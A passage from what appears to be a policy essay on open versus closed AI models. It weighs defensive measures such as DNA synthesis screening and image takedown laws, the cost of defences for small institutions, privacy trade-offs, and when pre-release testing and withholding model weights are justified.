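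Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments help defensive AI tools spread widely and abandon export controls that do not achieve their aims. Better defences work whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open one or no AI at all. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whichever model helped design them. US law now gives social platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove sexual images published without consent, whether the images came from Grok or from a model on someone's laptop. But the victim has already suffered harm by then, and the law does not remove copies that people share privately.

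Defences also cost money, and the targets of attacks often have to pay for them. A large bank can install security fixes within hours, while a village clinic may have only one part-time technician. If governments choose open models and stronger defences, they will probably have to help places like the clinic pay for those defences.

Privacy can suffer under either approach. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Website operators worried about agents may ask every visitor to prove their identity, which would make it harder to read about an illness or a political movement anonymously. Confidential computing and credentials that prove only one fact, such as being over 18, can reduce the loss of privacy if regulators write rules that accept them.

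Where regulators should intervene depends on the harm. If a model could help an untrained person cause mass deaths, even a small chance that the defences would fail justifies testing it before release and withholding the weights. Mistakes on a tax return do not justify such limits, because the tax agency can audit the return and the household can correct it. Cyber attacks fall between these two cases, because delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time.
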